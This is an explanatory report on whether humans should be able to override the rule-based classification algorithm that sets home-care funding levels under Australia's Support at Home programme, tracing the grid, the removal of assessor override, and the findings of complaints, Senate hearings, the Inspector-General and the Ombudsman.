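# Human override of algorithmic funding decisions in public services: the arguments, and the evidence from Australian aged care

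## How the aged care algorithm sets funding, and what overriding it would mean

Support at Home is the Australian government programme that funds care for older people in their own homes, including nursing, help with showering, cleaning, meals, transport and therapy. It began on 1 November 2025, the day the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect, and has eight ongoing funding levels, known as classification levels. A trained assessor interviews the person and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A set of fixed rules, the classification algorithm, turns the answers into a level. Neither the assessor nor the official who formally makes the decision may change that level. Critics want a human to have that power. The government says that people with similar needs should get the same money, and that the way to achieve this is to apply the same rules to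 everyone.

Each level comes with a fixed annual budget. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* (2026), a guide from an online platform for care workers, lists the amounts that applied from 1 November 2025. For levels 1 to 8, they were about $10,700, $16,000, $22,000, $29,700, $39,700, $48,100, $58,100 and $78,100. The government indexes these budgets each 1 July, according to the care provider The CareSide, so the amounts since July 2026 differ somewhat. The hours of care a budget buys depend on the provider's prices and on what the person must contribute from their own income and assets. People whose needs fall below level 1 go to a separate scheme for entry-level help, the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (CHSP).

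### The four levels that came before

Until November 2025 the government funded this kind of care through Home Care Packages, which had four levels. The *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024), from the Department of Health and Aged Care (now Health, Disability and Ageing), describes these as covering basic, low-level, intermediate and high-level care needs. An assessment delegate, the official who makes the formal decision, chose the level with the help of a matrix that described each one in five domains: medical, social, physical, psychological, and "complexity / vulnerability". Someone might match the level 2 description in one domain and the level 4 description in another, and the delegate had to weigh the two.

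Support at Home therefore divided funding into more levels and used a rule to choose a person's level, where previously someone had chosen it using a guide. This complicates any comparison of the two systems, because a complaint about the new levels may mainly concern the boundaries between them rather than the use of a rule.

### One assessment, from referral to funding

Joan, an invented applicant, is 83, lives alone and has begun to struggle with showering and shopping. She registers with My Aged Care, the national entry point, whose staff screen her and refer her for assessment. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), triage comes next, and a triage delegate can find her ineligible for an assessment. If she passes triage, she joins a queue. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside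 hospitals was 53.5 days, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the federal audit office, the ANAO.

The assessor who eventually sees her works for an organisation contracted to the department. Non-clinical assessors can carry out home support assessments, but the more thorough comprehensive assessments require a clinical assessor, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). Clinical assessors typically come from nursing or allied health. Both kinds of assessor use the IAT. The department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* lists its parts as the reason for the assessment, existing support, health and function, support considerations and the support plan.

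The IAT contains 11 clinically validated scales, which are short standard tests of such things as memory, mood, mobility and continence. The assessor uses a scale only when the person meets the criteria for it, so most people never encounter most of them. *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a bundle of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, includes evidence of this. In it, the consulting firm Taylor Fry reviews the trial that supplied the algorithm's original data, which came from 22,002 assessments in a pilot that began in April 2023. Assessors used the depression scale and each of the two incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of those assessments. Taylor Fry thought this probably reflected how few people met the criteria. Assessors also rarely used the cognition scales in the first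 half of the trial, but this changed after the department wrote to stress their importance.

When the assessor finalises the IAT, the software produces a result, which the assessor must accept if they plan to recommend ongoing home support. They then write Joan's support plan with her, setting out her goals and the services that might meet them, and pass the file to an assessment delegate.

The delegate approves Joan's access to funded services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and decides her classification level under section 78. The delegate must decide the level by the criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, the detailed regulations made under the Act. For ongoing home support, those criteria are in section 81-10. Officials preparing to brief assessment organisations in late 2025 wrote that the section "does not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome".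 The delegate's decision has legal effect and Joan can challenge it, but the delegate has no choice about the level.

A separate points-based algorithm sets Joan's priority category, which affects how long she waits for funding but not how much she gets. Under section 87-5 of the Rules as first published (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a person gets one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, and being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person, and further circumstances add more. Five or more points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, two or three medium, and one or none standard. If living alone is the only listed circumstance that applies to Joan, she is in the standard category. The government has since amended this part of the Rules, and the August 2026 version of the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) includes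 a change to priority for people with motor neurone disease.

Joan then waits again, this time for a place, which she needs before she can spend the funding for her approved level. Her position in the queue depends on her priority category and how long she has waited. She may receive part of her budget first and the rest when funding becomes available.

### How answers become a level

The classification algorithm has three layers. The functional independence score, from 0 to 48, is higher for people who can manage more of daily life unaided. The needs met score, from 0 to 36, is higher when existing help better covers what the person cannot manage. A higher score on either means less need for funding. The third layer is a yes or no result for whether the person has significant "compounding factors", based on their scores on groups of questions about cognition and medical matters, social life,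 bladder and bowels, any carer, psychological state, and physical health and frailty.

This is section 81-10 as a grid, in the version that the Federal Register of Legislation published in September 2025:

| Functional independence | Needs met | No significant compounding factors | Significant compounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | Level 1 |
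| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Suppose Joan scores 25 for functional independence and 28 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors. She gets level 3, about $22,000 a year at the 2025 rates. If the assessor had judged that a neighbour's help with the shopping only partly covers what she needs, and that one answer had lowered her needs met score to 27, she would have got level 4 and about $7,700 a year more. She would also have got level 4 if the assessor had found significant compounding factors.

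Losing one point on functional independence has a much larger effect. If Joan's score falls to 24 while her needs-met score stays at 28, she moves from level 3 to level 6 and her budget more than doubles, to about $48,100 a year. Joan is an awkward case because her scores sit on two boundaries at once. Someone who scored 27 on function and 33 on needs met could lose two points on the first and five on the second and still be on level 3. But any rule that divides a continuous score into bands will leave some people next to a cut-off, and crossing this one moves them three levels.

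The grid starts from point totals, so to trace Joan's level back to an answer, an outsider also needs to know how many points each answer earns, which is not in section 81-10, and how the algorithm decides that compounding factors are significant. The second gap is more serious. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules spell out the layers for function and needs met, but that the regression equations behind the compounding factors "are not specified in the Rules". A regression equation is a weighted sum whose weights come from fitting it to past data. The official also said that the algorithm was not a black box, that independent experts could examine it, and that the algorithm for funding nursing home residents is no more open. The residential algorithm is more open in one respect, because the Rules name the study behind its compounding factors, a University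 of Wollongong project, but name no equivalent for home support.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* recounts that the department withheld the specifications for most of the programme's first year, despite requests for them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists reproduce the results of the department's software. Reproduction is the right test, because if nobody outside the department can run Joan's answers and get Joan's level, her family can check the grid but must take the yes or no on compounding factors on trust, and in most rows that answer makes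 a difference of a whole level.

There is also some reason to want a check on this layer in particular, because it relies partly on cognition, and assessors recorded limited data on cognition in the trial. That gap may not have lasted, since the department says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm.

### Why the department says this is not AI

When journalists called the tool AI, the department objected. In a statement in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, it said it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct aged care needs assessments and had no plans to introduce it. The department is right in the ordinary sense of "AI", because the classification algorithm does not learn from the cases it processes. The same answers always give the same level unless officials change the rules. The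 compounding factors were derived statistically, but the algorithm applies their fixed weights using only arithmetic.

This affects which evidence applies to the dispute. Much of the research on people overruling machines concerns systems that predict something that later turns out true or false, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Joan's level is not such a prediction, and no later event will show that level 3 was correct. The distinction does less to answer the critics' complaint, because a fixed rule can fit a particular person as badly as a learned one.

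Human judgement now enters the process through the assessors' answers. The department's briefing for assessment organisations describes assessors using clinical judgement to complete the IAT and to choose among the validated scales. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, made the same argument in Parliament. The argument has some merit, because whether a neighbour's help "meets" Joan's need for shopping is a matter of opinion, and two conscientious assessors could record it differently. The algorithm guarantees the same funding for the same answers, but people with the same needs could still receive different funding if their assessors answer differently.

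The assessor cannot give weight to something the questions leave out. The briefing's prepared answer on whether the calculation takes account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances only lists the three layers. According to that answer, a circumstance counts if a scored question captures it. Another prepared answer rules out overrides for First Nations people and points assessors to culturally appropriate scales within the IAT.

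### Five things people call an override

Suppose the assessor misheard Joan and recorded help from a neighbour who has in fact moved away. Changing that answer and running the algorithm again is an *input correction*. It leaves the rule alone. Since June 2026 a delegate who notices such a problem can send the IAT back to the assessor before deciding, and after the decision a delegate has 42 days to request a correction. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* gives the critics' response, which is that they were never mainly worried about typing errors. Their question is whether accurate answers produce a suitable level. (If Joan's health gets worse after the interview, that is a different matter again, and grounds for a reassessment.)

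Now suppose every answer is right but the assessor still thinks level 3 is too low. Replacing it with level 4 without changing the answers would be *substitution*, which is override in the strict sense. The department has prohibited substitution for ongoing levels since 1 November 2025. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust the result.

The assessors' software still has an override function, which has its own heading in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026). Assessors use it to recommend something other than ongoing home support, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a nursing home. The software prompts them for a reason, and the department monitors how they use the function. A statement that assessors can still override the IAT may therefore refer only to this function,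 and not mean that they can change Joan's funding.

The assessor might instead *recommend an exception* and leave the decision to someone with the authority to grant it. The department expects to open such a route, the escalation pathway, in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, distinguishes it from a full human override because the assessor can start the process but does not control the result.

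Within 28 days of receiving the notice, Joan can ask the department in writing for an *internal reconsideration* of her section 78 decision. If that fails, she can seek *tribunal review*, in which the Administrative Review Tribunal, a body independent of the department, decides the case afresh. Reviewers can find different facts, and might conclude that Joan's needs met score should have been 27. But they must apply the same law as the delegate, including the grid, and if they agree with every score, section 81-10 on its face allows only level 3. The two routes therefore don't fully support the claim, which people sometimes make, that a human already has the last word.

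## How assessors lost the power to override

Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that the government had decided, before its May 2024 budget, that no human would be able to change the algorithm's result. Assessors learned of this in the last days of October 2025. In the meantime the department had issued guidance under which assessors could apparently change the result. The delay of almost eighteen months in telling assessors explains much of the later dispute over whether they had lost a power.

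### The 2023 trial and its review

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told the inquiry work on the IAT began with prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, said assessors in that trial could override the result.

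The national trial that followed in April 2023 ran for three months and produced the 22,002 assessments. It was mainly meant to collect enough data to refine the classification system. Taylor Fry's review of those data is among the papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The firm asked only whether the data were complete, whether the scales measured what they were meant to measure and did so reliably, and whether the sample over-represented people with unusually high or low needs. It did not examine the model that the department was building from the data.

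Taylor Fry mainly judged the data for a classification system that, in 2024–25, would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period with no direct effect on funding. It treated the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as an important consideration and a limit on its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. The firm also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely on the review alone.

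The review therefore neither supports the idea that the algorithm was ready to decide by itself nor warns against letting it. Taylor Fry gave no advice on whether to restrict human oversight, although Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says the government restricted it against expert advice. The question was still open when the firm wrote its review. Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would inform "the extent to which a human decision-maker retains final responsibility".

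### A decision before the 2024–25 budget

At the 2026 inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked who had removed the override. Greg Pugh, the first assistant secretary responsible for home support, answered that the decision was "made by government". The decision was dated at the hearing to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and Rintoul gives the same timing in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Pugh could not say when officials had first briefed the government on the possibility of using an algorithm, and took the question on notice.

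The officials testified about two years after the event, and their testimony does not identify the minister or ministers who decided or show which test results they had seen. The department now cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 as evidence for the algorithm, but that financial year began in July 2024, after the budget. If the officials have the timing right, the government decided to exclude human judgement before anyone had carried out those assessments. The national data it could have drawn on came from the 2023 trial, which Taylor Fry had reviewed mainly for a system in which people still made the funding decisions.

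### The May 2025 guide

A year after that budget, the department issued a guide for the assessment workforce. According to HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025), the guide explicitly allowed assessors to accept or adjust the IAT's result, using buttons in the software, and encouraged them to consider the person's goals and add their own recommendations.

The guide probably let assessors override the algorithm's outcome, though HelloCare's description leaves some doubt. "Adjust" could have meant only the kind of change that is still allowed, such as recommending short-term restorative care instead of ongoing help. But HelloCare describes the November instructions as a reversal of the guide, and its *Robo aged care?* (2026) reports that the ABC, the public broadcaster, also found early departmental guidance telling assessors they could override the outcome.

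The guide is hard to reconcile with the officials' evidence. The people who wrote it may not have known what the government had decided a year earlier, or the decision may have been less settled than Pugh's answer implies. Or perhaps officials knew of the policy but wrote the guide before they had worked out what the detailed law would permit. By September 2025 that law had been published, in the grid of section 81-10.

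### October 2025

On 14 October Rachel Blackwood, the assistant secretary in charge of the assessment system, sent Pugh an email headed "Dot points on override", marked high importance. She began by restating the law on who decides levels. The readable text breaks off in the middle of a sentence about how the algorithm will be used. The department withheld material around it under an exemption for internal deliberations.

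Over the following week officials passed around and commented on a list of example scenarios. The scenarios had come up while staff were writing guidance on the IAT's result, and one official had made them more general so that the group could test them. The department withheld the scenarios themselves. On 19 October an official wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". This may refer to whether anyone had legal authority to depart from the algorithm, but that is a guess because the surrounding passages are blacked out, some under legal privilege.

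The emails show that senior officials were still working on the guidance twelve days before launch, but not that anyone decided in October to remove the override. They are consistent with either an old policy whose paperwork was late or a late change of mind.

The department issued the new instruction on 31 October, the day before the Act commenced, in a notice announcing version 8.1 of the assessment manual. Officials also prepared talking points for calls to every assessment organisation that day and planned a short meeting with managers for the following week. Providers and assessors told The Medical Republic that they had heard of the change only a few days before 1 November, which is broadly consistent with the date of the notice. Because the department told its workforce in writing, a later claim by HelloCare (2026) that the override was removed without any announcement is true of the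 general public at most.

In the manual's list of changes, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the new section only as "Guidance on how to use the IAT Outcome", so someone who relied on that list could still have missed the change. In the manual, the department also withdraws an earlier guide to the assessment system, evidently the one from May, and tells staff not to refer to it.

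### Which overrides survived

According to the notice and talking points, assessors kept the override function only for three short-term services and residential care. The short-term services are the Restorative Care Pathway, the End-of-Life Pathway, and transition care, which helps people after a hospital stay. Residential care can be permanent or respite, but the notice allows an override for it only if the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support.

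Assessors could no longer change the amount of ongoing home support a person was allocated, for example by moving someone from level 3 to level 4. The talking points extend the ban to the entry-level scheme, the CHSP, so an assessor who thought a person placed there needed level 1 could not make that change either.

At least at first, the ban seems to have relied on instructions to assessors rather than a block in the software. Officials prepared to tell anyone who asked that if an assessor changed a classification anyway, the software would prompt for a reason, as it does for a permitted override, and the department would raise the matter with the assessment organisation under its contract. They promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted.

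Officials said in the talking points they had "clarified" when overrides were allowed. The same document contains a prepared question that begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". HelloCare reported that the minister, Sam Rae, blamed "misunderstanding" for claims that the override had been removed, in a radio interview in March 2026.

Both sides are partly right. Once the Act commenced, the Rules left no legal room to change an ongoing level, so in the narrow sense there was no override power under the new law for the department to remove. But assessors who believed they had lost something had reason to. Under Home Care Packages a delegate had chosen the level, assessors in the 2022 trial could override the tool, and the department seems to have told the workforce in May 2025 that they would be able to do so under the new system.

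### The reasons the department gave

According to the talking points, the change was meant to provide equal funding for equal needs, and an algorithm built on more than 22,000 assessments would allocate money consistently, based on clinical need. Officials also told assessment organisations that "clear legal guidance" supported the update.

The government had written the Rules, so the legal point explains why an assessor could not change a level in November 2025, but not why the government wanted that result. The appeal to clinical need relies on the 2023 trial. A large set of assessments can help designers build a sensible formula, but it cannot show that a clinician is wrong to disagree with the formula about a particular person.

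Pugh told the inquiry that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of Home Care Packages were approved at level 4, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60%. He added that some people had received more funding than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent package funds. On their own, these figures are only suggestive evidence for a uniform rule, because needs differ between places and money can go unspent when a provider has no staff to send.

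The $4 billion is also relevant to a dispute about motive. Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the government's advisory panel for the IAT, said that the system was designed to reduce spending. Rae denied this on ABC radio in June 2026, saying, "This has not been based on any financial savings" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026, transcript). Pugh listed over-allocation among the faults of the old system, which makes it difficult to believe that money played no part. But moving money from people who have too much to people who have too little is different from reducing total spending, and in March Rae had described the aim as redirecting the unspent funds to those in genuine need. The released papers show no savings target.

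### The working group's account

Lynda Henderson represented the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people using aged care, on the working group that helped shape the tool. She says the group intended something flexible and centred on the person, and HelloCare reported in June 2026 that she called the final system a fundamental betrayal of that intention. She now receives care under Support at Home.

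Henderson cites the assessor's notes as a sign of the original intention. The IAT has free-text fields for detail that the scored questions do not capture, and Atkinson told the inquiry that assessors in the trials had valued them. She also confirmed that the algorithm does not use them. They help the assessor write the support plan. An assessor might note, for example, that a woman with failing sight manages only because she knows her own house. If a human can change her funding level, that note might affect it. Otherwise, the note can influence how she spends her budget but not its size.

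Her account is good evidence of what the designers expected, and the 2022 trial supports it, but her account is weaker evidence about the government's decision. The officials' chronology suggests that the advisory group may have designed the tool on the assumption that people could overrule it, while ministers decided separately whether to allow this.

### Consultation and audit of the final version

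Officials conceded at a Senate Estimates hearing in 2026 that there had been no consultation on the final algorithm, Rintoul reports. An outside organisation had looked at the data used to develop it, but no aged care provider, advocacy group or independent expert had audited the levels it produced. HelloCare (2026) reports from the same round of hearings that the department never trialled the final algorithm and did not consult providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

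Blair Comley, the department's secretary, answered that critics exaggerated how much the final version differed from the tested ones. He said there was "a very significant line of sight" from each round of validation to the next, and that the department had its own clinicians. He also argued that public policy was moving from evaluating only the finished product to checking each step along the way. But he found it difficult to say whether the final algorithm was, for example, 97% the same as the one tested.

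Checking each step can work if the later changes have small effects, but he could not quantify those effects. In a system of bands, the size of an effect is hard to judge from the formula alone. One point on functional independence moved Joan up three levels. An adjustment that left 97% of the algorithm untouched could still change the funding of many people near a cut-off. The way to find out is to run the final version on real cases and have clinicians look at the results.

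Comley also described the 200,000 assessments as part of trials in the design phase. According to EconoTimes, the department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that only the 22,000 from 2023 were live trials, and that the 200,000 were assessments completed in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The second description is more precise. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

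### The reported warning to the minister

The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says the department warned Rae three days before the rollout, which would be 29 October 2025, that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm. It cites emails released under freedom of information.

The emails the department released neither confirm nor disprove this claim. The October messages with readable dates, from the 14th, 19th and 20th, are between officials, and the notice and talking points prepared for 31 October are addressed to assessment organisations. The readable text contains no message to the minister, but the department blacked out a good deal, and other emails may exist outside this release.

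An email of that date, if genuine, would show that Rae knew before launch that assessors could not change a level, but it would not prove the critics' case. "Warned" suggests that officials saw a danger and the minister ignored it, but they could equally have been briefing him on the effect of a policy the government had adopted the year before.

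## What complaints, hearings and the Ombudsman found

No outside body had audited the levels that the final algorithm produced, so evidence that some were wrong had to come from the people who received them. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the IAT by mid-April 2026, five and a half months into Support at Home. By the end of November, two official watchdogs and a Senate committee had each recommended that a human be able to change the algorithm's result, though neither watchdog had measured how often it was wrong.

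### Why the complaints give no error rate

Hundreds of complaints would be alarming among 2,000 assessments but much less so among 200,000. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) reports how many assessments were completed in the last quarter of 2025 and how long they took. But the system also assesses people for entry-level help and nursing homes, so the right comparison is with the smaller number of people whose home care funding the algorithm decided.

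The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which allows a rough comparison. At that rate, assessors would have completed over 90,000 between November and mid-April, and even 900 complaints would be about 1% of them. If only one in ten people with a wrong level complained, and all the complaints were justified, the error rate would be about 10%. If most complainants had the level a careful clinician would have chosen, the error rate could be well under 1%.

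Complaint figures probably undercount the problems people have. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, argues in a 2026 submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, that complaining places an undue burden on older people, especially those who lack the confidence, support or capacity to complete a formal process. Someone with dementia who lives alone may not know they have grounds to complain.

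Other factors increase the number of complaints. Open Forum describes complaints about the process as increasing significantly, but the programme was new, and people had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy with it. The Inspector-General cites a national survey by the Retirement Village Residents Association, with 2,451 responses, in which residents reported long waits, higher out-of-pocket costs, reduced services and trouble finding a provider. These problems could all occur even if the algorithm chose the right level.

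Complaints also reveal only the errors that give people too little support. A person who needs level 4 and gets level 6 has no reason to ring the Ombudsman. The department justified the new system partly by saying that the old one had given some people too much, and complaints would not reveal cases of that kind.

The department doesn't appear to have published how many people asked it to reconsider their level, or how many got a different one. Those figures would help a little, but they would mostly measure mistakes in the assessment answers. A reviewer who agrees with every answer must confirm the level even if it fits the person badly, and that outcome would appear in the figures as a correct decision.

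If assessors had been able to override the algorithm, the department could have counted how often they did so, in which direction and why, which would have supplied some of the missing data. Without that power, the direct way to estimate an error rate is to draw a random sample of finished assessments, send clinicians who don't know the results to see the same people, and compare the levels they would choose with the algorithm's. Two clinicians would need to see some of the people separately, because clinicians sometimes disagree with each other. There is no sign that anyone has done such a study.

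### What went wrong in particular cases

Individual cases can't fill that gap, but they help to show where a fault lies and therefore what remedy it needs. A second assessor can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a bad rule, which will give the same bad result however carefully the form is filled in.

The Inspector-General describes a person with a longstanding disability, worsening health and a highly unsuitable home. An assessor interviewed them only by telephone, and the assessment missed important mobility needs. Their condition deteriorated and they went into hospital, then into respite care, where clinicians found that the person needed a mobility scooter to stay independent. When they needed their Support at Home funding most, they had already lost it by the time they approached the Inspector-General's office.

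The fault here seems to lie in how the assessor had to collect the answers. A power to override would probably have changed nothing, because an assessor who has never seen the home has little reason to doubt the result. The Inspector-General has repeatedly heard that many assessors think older people understate how much help they need, and this is harder to notice over the telephone, especially in someone with dementia. She wants telephone assessments used only as a last resort, for instance in very remote places with few assessors.

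A case raised in the Senate suggests the opposite. In *Senate Speech*, the opposition senator Paul Scarr read out a woman's account of her husband, who got no home support after an IAT assessment. She said the assessor, the couple's doctor and her husband's specialists were all surprised and disappointed, and that she was "clearly not coping".

The assessor was surprised by the result, despite having filled in the answers and being able to change any that looked wrong. This suggests that the answers were probably what the assessor believed and that the problem came from how the algorithm used them. Nobody can confirm this without the man's scores, but if he was refused because of the classification grid, there are only a few possible explanations. He may have scored 42 or more for functional independence, in which case nothing else he or his wife told the assessor could have lifted him to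 level 1. Or he may have scored between 35 and 41 with no significant compounding factors.

He may instead have scored between 35 and 41, with his wife's help raising his needs met score to 31 or more. Compounding factors make no difference in that row, so her answers to the IAT's questions about carers could not have helped him. Her care would have been a reason to give him nothing, even as she struggled to keep providing it. Limited money could reasonably go first to people who have nobody, but help from an exhausted spouse may not last, and this row of the grid cannot reflect that.

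In a newspaper interview that Scarr quoted, Lynda Henderson, who sat on the working group for the tool, also blamed a "ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm", not the assessment or its questions.

### Dementia and the weight on physical function

The Inspector-General's broader criticism is that the scoring considers functional independence first and gives it too much weight. A person with serious dementia may be physically able to shower and dress but need someone watching to do either safely. If the algorithm treats that person as independent, it steers them towards low funding before it considers their cognition.

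The grid confirms part of this. Anyone who scores 35 or more for functional independence can get level 1 at most, however severe their dementia. Further down the grid, the result for compounding factors is a single yes or no, so someone with dementia, depression, incontinence and a failing carer gets the same one-level rise as someone who only just qualifies.

It is harder to tell whether people with dementia actually score 35 or more, because that depends on whether the function questions let an assessor record that someone needs supervision with a task they can physically perform. If they do, an assessor who gives a high score to a person who can't safely shower alone has answered wrongly, and better training would help. If the questions ask only about physical ability, the fault is in the tool. The Inspector-General gives no case with its scores, so her criticism shows how the grid could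 go wrong for people with dementia but not how often it does.

She also argues that a real assessment of need would consider what support a person requires, which services would provide it and how much those services cost. The algorithm instead goes straight from scores to a funding level, and the person then has to fit their care to the budget. This would happen even if every answer were accurate and the boundaries between levels were well placed.

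### Motor neurone disease and the priority points

Scarr also raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who ended up with less care. The disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, often within a few years, exposed a fault in the other algorithm, which determines how long people wait.

Besides the points for living alone, cognitive impairment and Indigenous status, the priority rule gives one point for being homeless or at risk of it, one for having waited more than six months in a small rural town or a remote area, and two for needing home support urgently. A person needs five points to count as urgent. Suppose Joan lives alone in a city, develops dementia and needs help straight away. She gets one point for living alone, one for dementia and two for urgency, a total of four. She can reach the urgent category only if she is also Indigenous or at risk of losing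 her home.

A person with motor neurone disease could get no more than two points if they were not Indigenous, lived with a partner in a city, had a secure home and could think clearly. That meant medium priority, which has an estimated wait of six to seven months, whereas an urgent rating is supposed to bring care within one month.

The Inspector-General reported that at the end of 2025 only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue, about one in a thousand, had an urgent rating. Most city residents cannot get enough points for that rating, and it is hard to believe that almost none of them needed care within a month. A small share is not a mistake in itself, since a priority category that covered most of the queue would be useless, and the Inspector-General accepts that funding is finite.

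On 6 June 2026 the government amended the rule so that anyone with a diagnosis of motor neurone disease at the time of assessment gets all five points. The amendment gives no one discretion, and it helps every person with the diagnosis, including those whose assessor would never have thought to argue for them. But it came seven months after the programme began and followed public pressure over a disease that has a national charity. A person with a rarer illness that progresses just as fast still has to score five points from the old list.

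### The Inspector-General and the human rights commissioners

In her July submission, the Inspector-General recommended that by 31 December 2026 clinical assessors be able to override inappropriate results and officials have discretion to approve reasonable supports based on need. The idea of giving officials this discretion came from the government's Aged Care Taskforce. She also asked the government to act on the Ombudsman's findings within six months of their release, and to confirm that its planned evaluation of Support at Home would check whether people get appropriate funding for their full needs.

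Her evidence that the algorithm produces wrong levels is weaker than these recommendations might suggest. She attributes it to "media coverage and anecdotal accounts". She calls the poor outcomes "suspected", but in the same sentence says that flaws in the tool's design cause them. The telephone case shows that some bad outcomes have other causes. Her criticisms of the rules are stronger, because anyone can check them against the published grid and points.

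She has also heard of people whose level was so far below what they needed that they felt they had to enter a nursing home. She doesn't say how many have moved for this reason, but if it is common, underfunding is expensive for the government as well as for the person. By her figures, residential care costs taxpayers around $123,000 a year for each person, while supporting someone at home costs around $30,000.

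The home care provider Silverchain told the same inquiry that the assessment system was not working effectively and that restrictive support plans forced people into repeated reassessment. Providers see how a low funding level affects their clients, but they also earn more when clients' budgets are larger. Reassessment is also a slow remedy. The Inspector-General reported that 98,606 referrals for assessment were still waiting at the end of March 2026.

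The Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner had welcomed the Ombudsman's decision to investigate in April. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), they called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. GovTech Review's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman's IAT probe* (2026) lists the concerns behind the statement, including whether the department was prohibiting people from overriding automated decisions and whether the routes for review were accessible and effective.

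The commissioners spoke before any official findings, so their statement is about which safeguards an automated system should have and adds no evidence about wrong levels. "Human oversight" is also a weaker demand than override, because a government could argue that an official who can refer a case upwards but not change the result provides oversight. The Inspector-General said that the escalation pathway the minister outlined in July appeared to fall well short of human override, and that she could not tell whether the government agreed with the principle.

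### The Ombudsman's report

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation began in April, it covered complaints about the IAT but not the algorithm itself. HelloCare reported that critics thought this distinction close to absurd. Clare Sullivan, chief executive of the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, made the same objection in the charity's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), calling the investigation an important first step that risked missing the central issue.

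The report of 26 October 2026 went further than she had feared, but not as far as she had asked. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman examined the two algorithms, assessors' legal powers and what the public could find out about how the system works. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got wrong results.

The main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. One concern was that assessors could not change an automated decision even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. This finding about administration could be sound even if the algorithm gave nearly everyone a suitable level, because the few people given an unsuitable one would still have nobody who could change it.

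The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers lead to a result, and that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box", a description an official had rejected in an internal email a year earlier. Both had a point, because the IAT uses a fixed formula that an expert with the full specification could trace step by step, but a family without the specification could not.

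The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This is override in the strict sense, but the power would go to the official who signs the decision, not the assessor who meets the person. The delegate would depend heavily on what the assessor had written, including the free-text notes.

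"Best interests" is a much broader ground than "clinically inappropriate", which requires a delegate to find something wrong with the result. Read on its own, "best interests" might cover almost anyone, since few older people would be worse off with a bigger budget. Parliament would have to define the phrase more narrowly. Otherwise, delegates could use it to raise most people's levels, and the standard rule would have little effect.

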